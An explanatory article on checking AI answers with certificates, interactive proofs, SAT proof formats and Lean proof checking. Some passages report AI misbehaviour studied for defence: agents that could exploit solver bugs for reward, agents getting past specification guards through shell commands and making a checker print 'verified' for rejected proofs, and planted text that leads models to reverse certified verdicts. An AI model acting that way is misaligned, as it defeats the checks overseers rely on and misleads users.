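# How to Verify an AI's Answer Without Trusting the AI: Certificates, Interactive Proofs and Independent Checks

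## What does it take to trust an answer without trusting its source?

Verification without trust means accepting or rejecting an answer on evidence that anyone can check, so that the competence and honesty of its source no longer matter. The methods come from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, and from cryptography, where designers assume that the other party may cheat. Computer scientists first used them on ordinary software and rented computers. They now also apply them to AI models, because many users could not have produced a model's answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, and cannot judge them by reading. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) describes systems that deliver a checkable certificate with each result.

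Suppose a language model answers that 8051 is composite, meaning that it is the product of two smaller whole numbers, and suppose the model has been right on 99% of such questions in the past. The user still does not know whether this answer is correct. If the model adds that 83 × 97 = 8051, the user can confirm the answer with one multiplication, and could do so even if the factors came from a rival model, a child or a random number generator. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls having five minutes to factor 8051 in a school contest, without a calculator. Pomerance missed the trick, which is to notice that 8051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7), but checking the result does not require it. Pomerance observes that when a factoring method ends by naming a factor, the claim is easy to check, so people can use methods that no one has proved to work in general.

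The prover is the party that supplies the answer and the evidence, and the verifier is the party or procedure that decides whether to accept. Here the model is the prover, and the verifier is a multiplication followed by a comparison. The specification is the exact statement of what counts as a correct answer, which here is that 8051 = a × b for whole numbers a and b greater than 1. The trusted base is everything that must work properly for acceptance to mean that the answer is correct. It includes the arithmetic of whoever multiplies 83 by 97, but not the model.

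### Averages and guarantees

A source can be right 99% of the time and still make errors that are far from random. Suppose a routine checks whether a number is divisible by any smaller prime below 60, and calls the number prime if it isn't. On the whole numbers from 2 to 9,999, this routine is wrong 91 times, so it is about 99.1% accurate. Its errors are exactly the composite numbers in that range with no prime factor below 60. One of them is 8051, which the routine will call prime every time it is run.

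Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, state the difference formally. Benchmark accuracy is an average over an input distribution μ, that is, over some particular way of drawing questions:

Pr[the model answers x correctly] ≥ 0.99, for x drawn at random from μ.

This is an average-case guarantee. It gives no bound for any particular x, and it stops applying when the questions no longer come from μ. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input, including inputs picked by an opponent. In the MIT lecture notes *Self-Proving LLMs*, Gozon and Tian (2026) compare the user to a patient before a risky operation, who may know that one patient in 100 dies but cares more about whether they will be the one.

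There are two worst-case guarantees for a verifier V. The verifier receives an input x and a claimed answer y, then receives either a single message from a prover P or messages over several rounds.

- Completeness: there is an honest prover P* such that, for every input x and its correct answer y, Pr[V accepts (x, y) after hearing from P*] = 1.
- Soundness: for every prover P, every input x and every wrong answer y, Pr[V accepts (x, y) after hearing from P] ≤ s.

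The soundness error s is the largest probability with which any prover can get a wrong answer accepted. The probabilities come from the verifier's random choices and any the prover makes. Multiplying two factors involves no randomness, so a correct pair always passes and s is 0. Some definitions also let completeness fail occasionally. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) allows an error of up to 1/3 for both completeness and soundness.

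Soundness must hold against every prover, and informal checks tend to fail this requirement. Suppose a verifier for composite numbers checks that the two factors multiply to the number, but not that both exceed 1. It makes no mistakes over thousands of answers from honest solvers, because they never offer 1 as a factor. But 8053 is prime, and a prover that sends 1 × 8053 will always get it accepted as composite, so the verifier's soundness error is 1 despite its record. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, raise the same objection to using language models as judges. These judges agree well with people overall, but an answer's position and length bias them, and they favour answers they wrote themselves. A prover could exploit any of these biases.

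### Shrinking the error by repetition

Many verifiers must choose their questions at random, because a prover that could predict the questions could prepare all its replies in advance, and the questioning would add nothing to a single written message. Random questions leave some chance of accepting a wrong answer, but repeating the check reduces it. If one run passes a wrong answer with probability at most s, a verifier that does k runs with fresh random choices and accepts only if every run passes will accept a wrong answer with probability at most sᵏ. With s = 1/2, that limit is 1 in 1,024 after ten runs and about 1 in 8.4 million after 23. Shu and colleagues set the latter as the limit for every case in Merlin-Bench, their test of whether AI models can convince a formal verifier.

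Repetition helps much less when a single run rarely catches an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser who looks for a conflict in a conference schedule by checking one of its J requirements at random. If a conflict exists, one check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. With 100 requirements and a single conflict, the chance s that a check misses it is 0.99, and the organiser needs 459 random checks to push the error below 1%. Checking all 100 requirements once would give certainty. Much of the ingenuity in proof systems therefore goes into rewriting a claim so that one error anywhere shows up in a large share of the possible checks.

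The formula also needs a proven value of s. *Trust but Verify* (2026) gives the same bound, q to the power T, for a dialogue of T rounds, where q is the chance that a false claim passes one round. But the paper offers no guaranteed q when the verifier is itself a language model, since such a verifier can miss a flawed argument on any subject near the limit of its competence. Asking one model the same question ten times also doesn't have the effect of ten repetitions, because the model can make the same mistake each time, just as the routine that stops at 60 would call 8051 prime every time.

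Extra checks can also lower completeness. If a person carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, independently, and rejects at the first failure, a true claim survives ten checks with probability 0.90 and fifty checks with probability 0.61. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a review long enough to catch false claims but short enough to let true ones through. Whether such a review exists depends on the reviewer's skill and stamina. An algorithm that runs every check exactly does not face this trade-off when completeness is perfect.

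### Why checking must cost less than solving

Amit and colleagues' definition requires the verifier to be more efficient than the honest prover. Otherwise, the verifier could run the honest prover's computation itself and would not need a prover.

Complexity theorists usually consider an algorithm practical if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below a constant times some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. Doubling the input length quadruples the work for an algorithm that takes n² steps, but squares it for one that takes 2ⁿ steps, which soon becomes impractical to run.

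Someone who factors 8051 by trying the primes in order reaches 83 on the 23rd division, while checking the answer takes one multiplication. That difference is small, but it grows quickly with the number of digits. Multiplying two 65-digit primes by the school method takes about 4,200 single-digit multiplications, whereas trial division on their product would have to try candidates up to roughly 10⁶⁵. The sieve methods that Pomerance describes are much faster than trial division, but their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of digits. In 1984 a Cray supercomputer needed 32 hours to factor 2²⁵¹ − 1, though a person could multiply the five factors back together with pencil and paper.

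Polynomial time is a loose standard for efficiency, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰ steps meets it but is useless in practice. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of methods for checking outsourced computation, describes a stricter arrangement in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier in nearly linear time, so checking the answer takes little longer than reading the input.

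### Five tests for a check

For the source of an answer to stop mattering, a check has to pass five tests:

1. It is sound against any prover, with a soundness error that someone has proved and that is small enough for the use at hand.
2. It is complete for a prover that can exist, which is more than a mathematical possibility.
3. Its verifier is cheap compared with solving the problem.
4. Its trusted base is small.
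5. Its specification says what the user meant.

Without some form of completeness, the other demands are easy to meet. Namjoshi and Zuck (2025), in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*, point out that a validator that rejects everything is trivially sound. But the formal definition of completeness requires only that an honest prover exist in theory, and that prover may have unlimited computing power or even abilities that no computer has. For example, the number of steps a program takes to stop is good evidence that it stops, because a verifier can run the program for that many steps and check whether it has stopped. Every true claim of this kind has such a number, but no algorithm can find it in general.

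AI models have a milder form of this problem. Gozon and Tian note that completeness guarantees that an honest prover exists but doesn't show how to compute one, and that training a model for accuracy does not automatically train it to produce proofs. Merlin-Bench measures this shortfall with 100 cases in which the claim is true and the designers ran a strategy that the verifier accepted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol got only 62 accepted on average, within limits on time and tools, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra got 41. Among the 40 cases that require several rounds of questioning, Shu and colleagues found eight in which Sol had the right method but failed for some other reason. A rejection by a sound verifier is therefore weak evidence that an answer is wrong, because the prover may have failed to prove a correct answer.

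The idea of a trusted base is older than its use on AI. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) defines the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from the much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. Its example is a computer deciding whether to grant access to a file. Collecting the justification may mean searching databases and contacting distant servers, but these need not be trustworthy because a very simple algorithm can check the justification once it arrives. If an untrusted part breaks, the system may refuse legitimate access, but it will not grant unauthorized access. Likewise, when an AI prover is outside the trusted base, a bad model may leave the user without correct answers, but it cannot raise the chance of accepting a wrong one above s.

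The trusted base is easy to underestimate. A check that runs on a computer depends on the processor, the operating system, the compiler and some mathematics. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues insist in *Certifying Algorithms* (2010) that a simple checking program is not enough, because the user must also understand why the evidence proves the answer. The reason is plain for 83 × 97. But the usual evidence that a network cannot be drawn on paper without crossing lines is one of two small forbidden patterns inside it, and Namjoshi and Zuck concede that a reader who does not know the theorem behind those patterns may remain unconvinced.

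No verifier can check that a specification matches what the user wants. A sorting program must put its output in order, and that output must be a rearrangement of the input. If the specification omits the second condition, a program that returns a row of zeros passes every time. In *Automation and Validation*, John D. Cook (2025) describes a real case from work for Amazon's drone programme. Cook examined collision-avoidance software that came with a formal proof of correctness, and found that the proof assumed unrealistic conditions, such as two objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude. Cook thinks people are far more likely to prove the wrong statement than proof-checking software is to miss an error. Many questions that people ask language models, such as what to say to a professor, have no exact specification.

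### Correct, authentic, persuasive

People who ask for a "verified" answer may want evidence that it is correct, that it came from a given model, or that its explanation is convincing. Evidence for one of these claims may provide no support for the others.

A customer who pays for an expensive model may want proof that the provider did not run a cheaper one instead, and cryptographers have designed proofs for this purpose. The soundness of these proofs concerns the model's identity. One version of soundness in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) requires that a cheater have only a small probability of getting a computation record accepted when its output matches that of a different model. If the right model itself answers that 8051 is prime, an honest provider can prove that the model gave that answer, but the answer is still false. The factors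 83 and 97 prove that 8051 is not prime, but they don't show who found them. Woodcock and colleagues make the same distinction for software in general, between checking that someone ran a given computation and checking that the computation meets a higher-level specification.

Explanations are more misleading because they look like evidence of correctness. A model's account of its reasoning can be plausible yet leave out the factors that biased its answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing. The protocol that Zhang and colleagues propose lets users ask the model for as much clarification as they like, but the clarification counts towards acceptance only if it leads to a check with a known chance of exposing a false claim,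 however the model replies.

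## Which answers can carry a certificate that anyone can check?

The factors 83 and 97 certify in one line that 8051 is composite. Complexity theorists use the name NP, short for "nondeterministic polynomial time", for the yes/no questions in which every correct "yes" has a short certificate like this one. More exactly, a question belongs to NP if some polynomial-time verifier V and some polynomial p meet two conditions for every input x:

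- If the correct answer is yes, there is a certificate w, no longer than p(length of x), for which V accepts (x, w).
- If the correct answer is no, V rejects (x, w) for every w.

These are completeness and soundness for a prover that sends one message to a verifier that makes no random choices. The soundness error is 0, and everyone who runs V on the same certificate gets the same verdict.

The class coNP contains the questions in which every correct "no" has such a certificate. "Is this number prime?" belongs to coNP, because two smaller factors prove a "no". The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time. It lies inside both NP and coNP, since a verifier can ignore the certificate and work out the answer itself.

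### Why absence is harder to certify than existence

The standard example of a question in NP is satisfiability, or SAT. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and the question is whether some assignment of values makes the formula true. To prove that one exists, a prover can send it to the verifier, who substitutes the values and checks the result. A claim that none exists covers all 2ⁿ assignments of n variables, or about 10³⁰ assignments when n is 100.

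A claim that something is the best includes the claim that nothing better exists. If the shortest route through a list of towns is 900 km long, then a 900 km route exists and no shorter one does. The route itself certifies only that a 900 km route exists.

Some claims of absence do have short certificates, but someone first has to find a mathematical reason for the absence. For example, the claim that 8053 is prime is a claim that it has no factors other than 1 and itself. Vaughan Pratt showed in 1975 that every prime has a short certificate, and for 8053 it can consist of the number 2 and the factorisation 8052 = 2² × 3 × 11 × 61. The verifier divides 8052 by each of its prime factors to get the exponents 4026, 2684, 732 and 132. It then checks that 2⁸⁰⁵² leaves remainder 1 when divided by 8053, and that 2⁴⁰²⁶, 2²⁶⁸⁴, 2⁷³² and 2¹³² leave other remainders (8052, 3497, 2180 and 6694). These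 checks show that the powers of 2 leave 8,052 different remainders before they repeat. None of these remainders shares a factor other than 1 with 8053, and together they are all the numbers from 1 to 8052, so 8053 is prime. With repeated squaring, the verifier can compute each power in at most a couple of dozen multiplications.

### Where the open questions stand

P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm. NP versus coNP is the question of whether claims of absence always have short certificates when the matching claims of existence do. For SAT, the question is whether every unsatisfiable formula has a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. If P equals NP, then NP equals coNP, because a polynomial-time algorithm settles the "no" cases as well as the "yes" cases. A proof that NP and coNP differ would therefore also prove that P and NP differ.

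Most theorists expect both pairs to differ, but no one has proved either, even though AI has recently produced results on related problems. On 7 October 2026, the day after OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, pointed out that P ≠ NP was not among them. Later that month, an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three variables per clause, takes time exponential in the number of variables n. The new algorithm takes roughly exp(n/√log n) steps, which is subexponential but still grows faster than any polynomial.

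On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials with arithmetic operations. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that this does not imply P ≠ NP, but quotes Aaronson's reaction that a proof of P ≠ NP may, for the first time, not be far away.

### Certifying algorithms

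The greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Two divisions, 252 = 14 × 18 and 198 = 11 × 18, confirm that 18 divides both numbers. To show that nothing larger does, the prover adds two coefficients, 4 and −5, and the verifier checks that

4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 1008 − 990 = 18.

Since 252 × 4 − 198 × 5 = 18, any number that divides both 252 and 198 also divides 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18. To certify 9 as the greatest common divisor, a prover would need integers a and b with 252a + 198b = 9. None exist, because 252 and 198 are both multiples of 18, which makes 252a + 198b a multiple of 18 too.

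Bézout's identity guarantees that suitable coefficients exist for every pair of positive whole numbers, so the certificate is complete as well as sound. The prover can also find these coefficients with little computation. Euclid's algorithm finds the divisor by repeated division: 252 = 198 + 54, then 198 = 3 × 54 + 36, then 54 = 36 + 18, and 18 divides 36. Working back through these lines gives 18 = 54 − 36 = 4 × 54 − 198 = 4 × 252 − 5 × 198. Amit and colleagues have trained language models to output such coefficients with their answers.

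McConnell and colleagues call a program that works this way a certifying algorithm. For each input, it returns an output and a witness, which a simple checker uses to confirm that the output is right. Two of them, Mehlhorn and Näher, had seen the need for one in their own software library, LEDA. An early version of its test for whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines answered "no" for a network that came with such a drawing. A certifying version has to support every "no" with one of the two forbidden patterns, which it could not have found in that network.

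A certificate of this kind proves the result but not how the program reached it. Dumas (2018), in *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud*, points out that it can therefore expose bugs in the implementation. Few people would want to recompute one of Dumas's examples, the rank (the number of independent rows) of a matrix with 1,911,130 rows and 1,955,309 columns. Researchers computed it once, in 2007, with a randomised algorithm that took 1,050 days of processor time.

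### Proving that an answer is the best

Many planning problems ask for the largest value of some quantity under linear constraints. Suppose the task is to maximise 3x + 2y subject to x + y ≤ 4, x ≤ 2 and x, y ≥ 0. A solver answers 10, at x = 2 and y = 2, and substituting these values confirms that 10 is possible. To prove that nothing higher is possible, the solver supplies a multiplier for each of the first two constraints, here 2 and 1. Doubling x + y ≤ 4 gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and adding x ≤ 2 gives

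3x + 2y ≤ 10

for every permitted x and y. The verifier needs to understand only that it may add inequalities and multiply them by positive numbers.

In general, if the task is to maximise c·x subject to Ax ≤ b and x ≥ 0, any multipliers u ≥ 0 with Aᵀu ≥ c prove that c·x is at most b·u, because c·x ≤ (Aᵀu)·x = u·(Ax) ≤ u·b. The duality theorem of linear programming states that whenever a best value exists, some multipliers prove a limit exactly equal to it. Multipliers can also show that constraints contradict one another. If we add x + y ≥ 5 to the problem above, subtracting it from x + y ≤ 4 gives the contradiction 0 ≤ −1. By Farkas' lemma, every contradictory system of linear inequalities has a combination like this.

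Duality no longer guarantees a limit equal to the best value when the variables must be whole numbers. The largest whole number x with 2x ≤ 3 is 1, but multiplying the constraint by 1/2 proves only that x ≤ 1.5. Rounding down fixes this case, but larger problems can require long chains of rounding and recombining, and no one knows a proof format that keeps these chains short in general. For this reason, *ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) does not accept duality certificates for whole-number variables in its system for grading AI-written optimisation problems.

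Zhu and Xu asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 to write programs that state 173 problems for a solver, with each problem described in two wordings. They compared each result with a reference version, using certificates that a separate program rechecked in exact arithmetic. Out of 346 attempts each, GPT-5.4 produced 334 usable formulations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 156 and Qwen3.5 produced 196. Of these, 49, 35 and 25 respectively ran without errors but provably differed from the reference, for example in which solutions they allowed or in the best value. A solver's proof of optimality for one of these formulations could be correct but apply to the wrong problem.

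To compare two formulations, the grading system searches for a way to match their variables. A matching that it finds serves as its own certificate. If it finds none, it returns "unknown", because a failed search does not prove that none exists. It rules out a matching that makes the two solution sets equal only if it can try every permitted one, and Zhu and Xu allow this only for problems with at most seven variables.

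### Proofs that a formula has no solution

SAT solvers take a formula as a list of clauses, each of which offers alternatives, and at least one alternative in every clause must be true. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an example with four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

Each of the four possible assignments breaks one clause, so the formula is unsatisfiable. A proof in the LRAT format ("linear resolution asymmetric tautology") shows this by adding two further clauses, each with a hint that lists the clauses to use and their order:

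5. x (hint: 1, 2)
6. the empty clause (hint: 5, 3, 4)

To check step 5, the verifier supposes that x is false. Clause 1 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 2 false, so x must be true. In step 6, clause 5 requires x to be true and clause 3 then requires y to be true, which makes clause 4 false. The empty clause has no alternatives, so nothing can make it true, and the original four clauses therefore cannot all be true.

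An older format, DRAT, leaves out the hints, so its checkers have to search for the clauses each step needs. Because an LRAT checker does no searching, it can be small enough for people to prove it correct.

Testing all four assignments would have been just as quick here. On a large formula, a solver derives millions of new clauses as it rules out parts of the search, and the proof must include the ones its conclusion depends on. In 2014 a 13-gigabyte proof for a case of the Erdős discrepancy problem drew attention for its size. Two years later, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem with a proof of about 200 terabytes, and in 2017 Heule produced a proof of about two petabytes for a problem on Schur numbers.

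The Pythagorean problem shows how much the two kinds of certificate can differ in size. It asks whether the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. This is possible for n = 7,824, and the certificate is a colouring that fits in under 1,000 bytes. The proof that it is impossible for n = 7,825 took 200 terabytes.

Proof length also depends on the format. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution, the kind of reasoning in the two steps above, needs exponentially long proofs to show that n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes. Formats that can introduce new variables have short proofs of the same fact. To prove that NP and coNP differ, someone would have to show that every format needs very long proofs for some formulas. According to *Prove any superpolynomial lower bound for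 AC0[p]-Frege*, an entry in a list of open problems, no one had proved this by August 2026 even for one fairly restricted format, which can do little beyond simple logic and counting modulo a prime number.

### Checking the solvers, and the checkers

Software verification depends heavily on answers of "unsatisfiable". Verus, a tool that checks Rust programs against a specification, turns each claim about a program into queries for the solver Z3. If Z3 finds no way for the program to break its specification, Verus accepts the program. Z3 is large and has had dozens of bugs that produced wrong answers. An AI agent that earns a reward whenever Verus accepts its code could learn to exploit such bugs.

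Philipp set out to remove the need to trust solvers, and had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write all the code and proofs. For each type of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification, a slow reference checker and a proof of the checker's soundness in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks formal proofs. Separate agents then wrote a fast checker in Rust and used Verus to verify it against a line-by-line copy of the specification. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but read none of the other code or proofs. Once a specification passed review, guard programs blocked the agents from changing it. A "trust manifest" listed everything the result still depended on.

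This design is circular at first, because the fast checkers rely on Verus, which relies on z3. To fix this, the agents modified z3 to write a certificate with each "unsatisfiable" answer. The certificates combine hinted steps like those in LRAT with steps for other kinds of reasoning, including multipliers for linear inequalities. Verus made 3,726 queries while verifying the three fast checkers and 17 small example programs. Two independently written checkers accepted the certificates for 3,710 of them, and a separate chain of tools certified the other 16. On one laptop, certifying the queries and validating their translation took 1,345 seconds, slightly less than the 1,405 seconds Verus took to verify the programs. The test included no third-party code, so it does not show how many queries from other people's programs the checkers could handle.

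The agents did the same for answer-set programming, in which users describe a planning or configuration problem as a set of rules and a solver looks for arrangements that satisfy them. Security analysts use it to claim that no attack on a protocol exists up to some bound, or that a set of countermeasures is the best available. The solver could write proofs for the chosen settings in 15,693 runs. Both checkers accepted the proof in 15,662 of those runs, and the other 31 produced no valid proof.

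Philipp then compared widely used tools with the new checkers and with other solvers, and found errors in five solvers and three proof checkers. Z3 reported that some satisfiable formulas about finite sets had no solution. Clasp, an answer-set solver, labelled a solution optimal when a better one existed. The checker lrat-check accepted the empty clause, with no hints, as proof that a formula had no solution, although setting one of its variables to true satisfies it. The checker drat-trim read −010 as −8, because it treated the leading zero as base-8 notation, and so found a contradiction that wasn't there. An untrusted prover could have used either checker's error to pass off a false claim.

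One of the five solvers, Sundance, produced valid proofs for the wrong problem because it ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. If a script assumed x = 1, withdrew it and then assumed x = 2, Sundance answered "unsatisfiable" and proved that x cannot equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker correctly accepted this proof, because the formula it received was contradictory. A sound verifier therefore has to read the original problem itself instead of relying on the prover's translation.

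Philipp's trusted base still includes Isabelle's core, several compilers and the part of Verus that translates Rust into logic. The translator has three known bugs that let false statements pass, although the checkers' code avoids the features that trigger them. The trusted base also includes the programs that read input files, which no human has reviewed, and the specifications. A human has to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, while the agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust.

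The guard programs were weaker than the checkers. When Philipp planted defects, the verified checker rejected all five false LRAT proofs. But two of three attempts to alter a protected specification succeeded, because the guard monitored editing tools but not ordinary shell commands. Tests that checked nothing also passed in all seven variants. After Philipp fixed these gaps, the same attacks failed, though the guards still run under the same user account as the agents they restrict.

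The specifications also require only soundness, so a checker that secretly rejected certain valid proofs would meet them. Philipp did not try to rule this out.

### From the verdict to the user

A verified checker can still report the wrong verdict. In one of Philipp's tests, an agent swapped the commands that end the checker's run. Verus still accepted the program, which then printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The soundness theorem covered the decision but not the message reporting it. Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of message and had the guards freeze the few lines that print it.

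The problem is harder when a language model reports the verdict. In many systems, a model translates the user's question into a formula, a solver decides whether the formula is satisfiable, and the model then explains the result in ordinary language. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied this last step with five open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters. They gave each model a formula and a correct, twice-checked verdict, and asked it to report whether the formula was satisfiable. Under neutral instructions, four models always reported the verdict correctly, and the fifth reversed it in 4 of 240 cases.

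Huang and Deng then planted misleading text in the material the model read, either inside the formula or in a note beside the verdict. The models gave the user the opposite of the certified answer in 295 of 480 trials, or 61%. Notes that only cast doubt on the result worked about as well as direct commands. In more than half of the reversals, the model repeated the solver's verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion, so a monitor that compared only the repeated verdict with the original would not have detected these cases.

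A warning in the model's instructions to distrust such material reduced the reversals to 14%, but an attack written with that warning in mind brought them back up to 43%. The models were small and the attacks followed fixed templates, so these rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

Huang and Deng's remedy works for any model. To catch every reversal, a monitor has to work out the correct conclusion from the verdict and compare it with what the model wrote. It can therefore show that conclusion to the user directly, so the model's wording no longer affects the answer. This guarantee covers only the yes or no, not any explanation the model adds. Huang and Deng also assume throughout that the formula correctly states the user's question.

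### Answers with no known short certificate

Some questions seem to lie outside both NP and coNP, such as how many assignments satisfy a formula. A list of satisfying assignments proves a minimum count, but it can be exponentially long and doesn't rule out others. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that counts satisfying assignments exactly in less than exponential time when the clauses have a fixed maximum length, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. A verifier could check a count by rerunning the algorithm, but that would take as much computation as finding the count in the first place.

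Winning strategies in games are similarly hard to certify. To prove that White can force a win from some position, a prover has to supply a reply to everything Black might do. If Black has ten options on each of 20 turns, there are up to 10²⁰ lines of play. Some positions may have a short proof, such as a quick checkmate, but no one knows how to write a short certificate for every winning position in chess-like games on boards of any size.

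Some kinds of claim cannot always be certified, however long the certificate. Every program that stops has a certificate in its step count. If every program that runs forever also had a certificate, and one sound verifier could check them all, anyone could find out whether a given program stops. They would alternate between running the program for one more step and testing the next possible certificate in a list of all finite texts, until either the program stopped or a certificate passed. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can settle this question for every program, so any sound verifier must leave some endless programs without a certificate. Other endless programs are easy to certify. If a program that receives no new input returns to exactly the same state at two different steps, those two step numbers prove that it will repeat itself forever.

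## How far can a machine-checked proof replace trust in its author?

An LRAT proof shows only that one formula has no solution, so it cannot express a claim about all prime numbers. For such claims, mathematicians use proof assistants, programs in which they can write almost any mathematical statement and a complete proof of it. The proof is the certificate, and a small program called a kernel verifies it by checking every inference. Leonardo de Moura started the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft in 2013, and OpenAI and Anthropic used it for their best-known mathematical results of 2026.

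### From a statement to a checked proof

Work in Lean starts with a formal statement. A very simple one is

A ∧ B → B ∧ A

which means that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. Next, someone has to find a proof. A person can write it by hand, run one of Lean's search programs, or ask a language model. The search may involve guesses and false starts, but it has to end in a proof object, a complete expression in Lean's basic language. Here the proof object is a function:

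h ↦ (second part of h, first part of h)

It takes any proof h of "A and B" and returns the two parts in the opposite order.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as 7 is an object of the type "whole number". The kernel works out the type of the object it receives and compares it with the statement. Since h proves "A and B", its second part proves B and its first part proves A, so the pair of them in that order proves "B and A", the required statement. If a prover sent the two parts in their original order, the kernel would reject the pair because it proves "A and B" instead.

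Nobody writes long proofs in this basic language. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes two layers in Lean. A large program called the elaborator translates shorthand written by people and models into the basic language, and the small kernel then checks the translation step by step. If the elaborator garbles a proof, the kernel rejects the result. But the elaborator also translates the statement being proved, and the kernel cannot check whether that translation matches what the author meant.

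Authors can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing "sorry", and they can add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean tracks both and can list everything a theorem assumes. *CollatzLayerA v8.1 Formal Verification of the Collatz Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) reports 215 theorems, no "sorry" and no error messages, but also two added axioms. The kernel's acceptance shows only that the conjecture is true if both axioms are true.

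### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the claim that, apart from a known family, all the points where a function called zeta equals 0 lie on one line in the complex plane. If so, the number of primes up to any given size stays close to a standard estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude.

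Anyone judging the proof by its source had reason to be suspicious. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026) reports that the announcement came the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Alpöge published a four-page note and 14 archives of Lean code, but no paper. An attempt to write the argument out as text had passed 250,000 pages. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Alpöge also admitted to presenting the argument before mastering the mathematics around it.

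None of this affected the check. A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of a separate set of checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files of the proof, 17,374,215 lines in total, without errors. The five main theorems, which include a generalised version of the hypothesis, assume only Lean's three standard axioms. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file.

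Checking the proof took far less time than finding it. Alpöge and Claude worked on the problem for about six weeks. The checker nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently of Lean's kernel, accepted the whole proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, or at most 37 hours of processor time. Another checker, lean4lean, at first failed to finish five of the 175,187 files because they reached its limit on computation steps, but it accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

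Human referees have struggled with much shorter proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use for oranges. According to Xataka, after four years of review a panel of twelve referees could say only that they were 99% sure of the proof. Hales then began a project to check it by computer. The project ran from 2003 to 2014.

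Confidence in the Riemann hypothesis also depends more on the kernel than confidence in Fermat's Last Theorem does. Anthropic published a formal proof of Fermat's theorem in September 2026, with 29,511 theorems in 13 million lines, but mathematicians had accepted a human proof since the 1990s, so a fault in the checker would not have put the theorem in doubt. The Riemann hypothesis had no earlier proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the new one extremely likely to be correct, but said that no human understood it yet. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

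### What a reader still has to trust

Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis on this evidence relies on the following:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
- The three standard axioms are acceptable. One says that two statements are equal if each implies the other. Another lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, as when they treat 1/2 and 2/4 as the same fraction. The third is a version of the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians use freely.
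- Lean's rules and these axioms do not contradict one another.
- At least one of the checkers that accepted the proof worked properly, along with the compiler, operating system and processor beneath it.
- The people who ran the checks reported them truthfully. Readers can drop this assumption by downloading the files and running a checker themselves, as dozens of people have done.

Alpöge, Claude and Anthropic are not on the list, and neither are the search programs that helped to build the proof.

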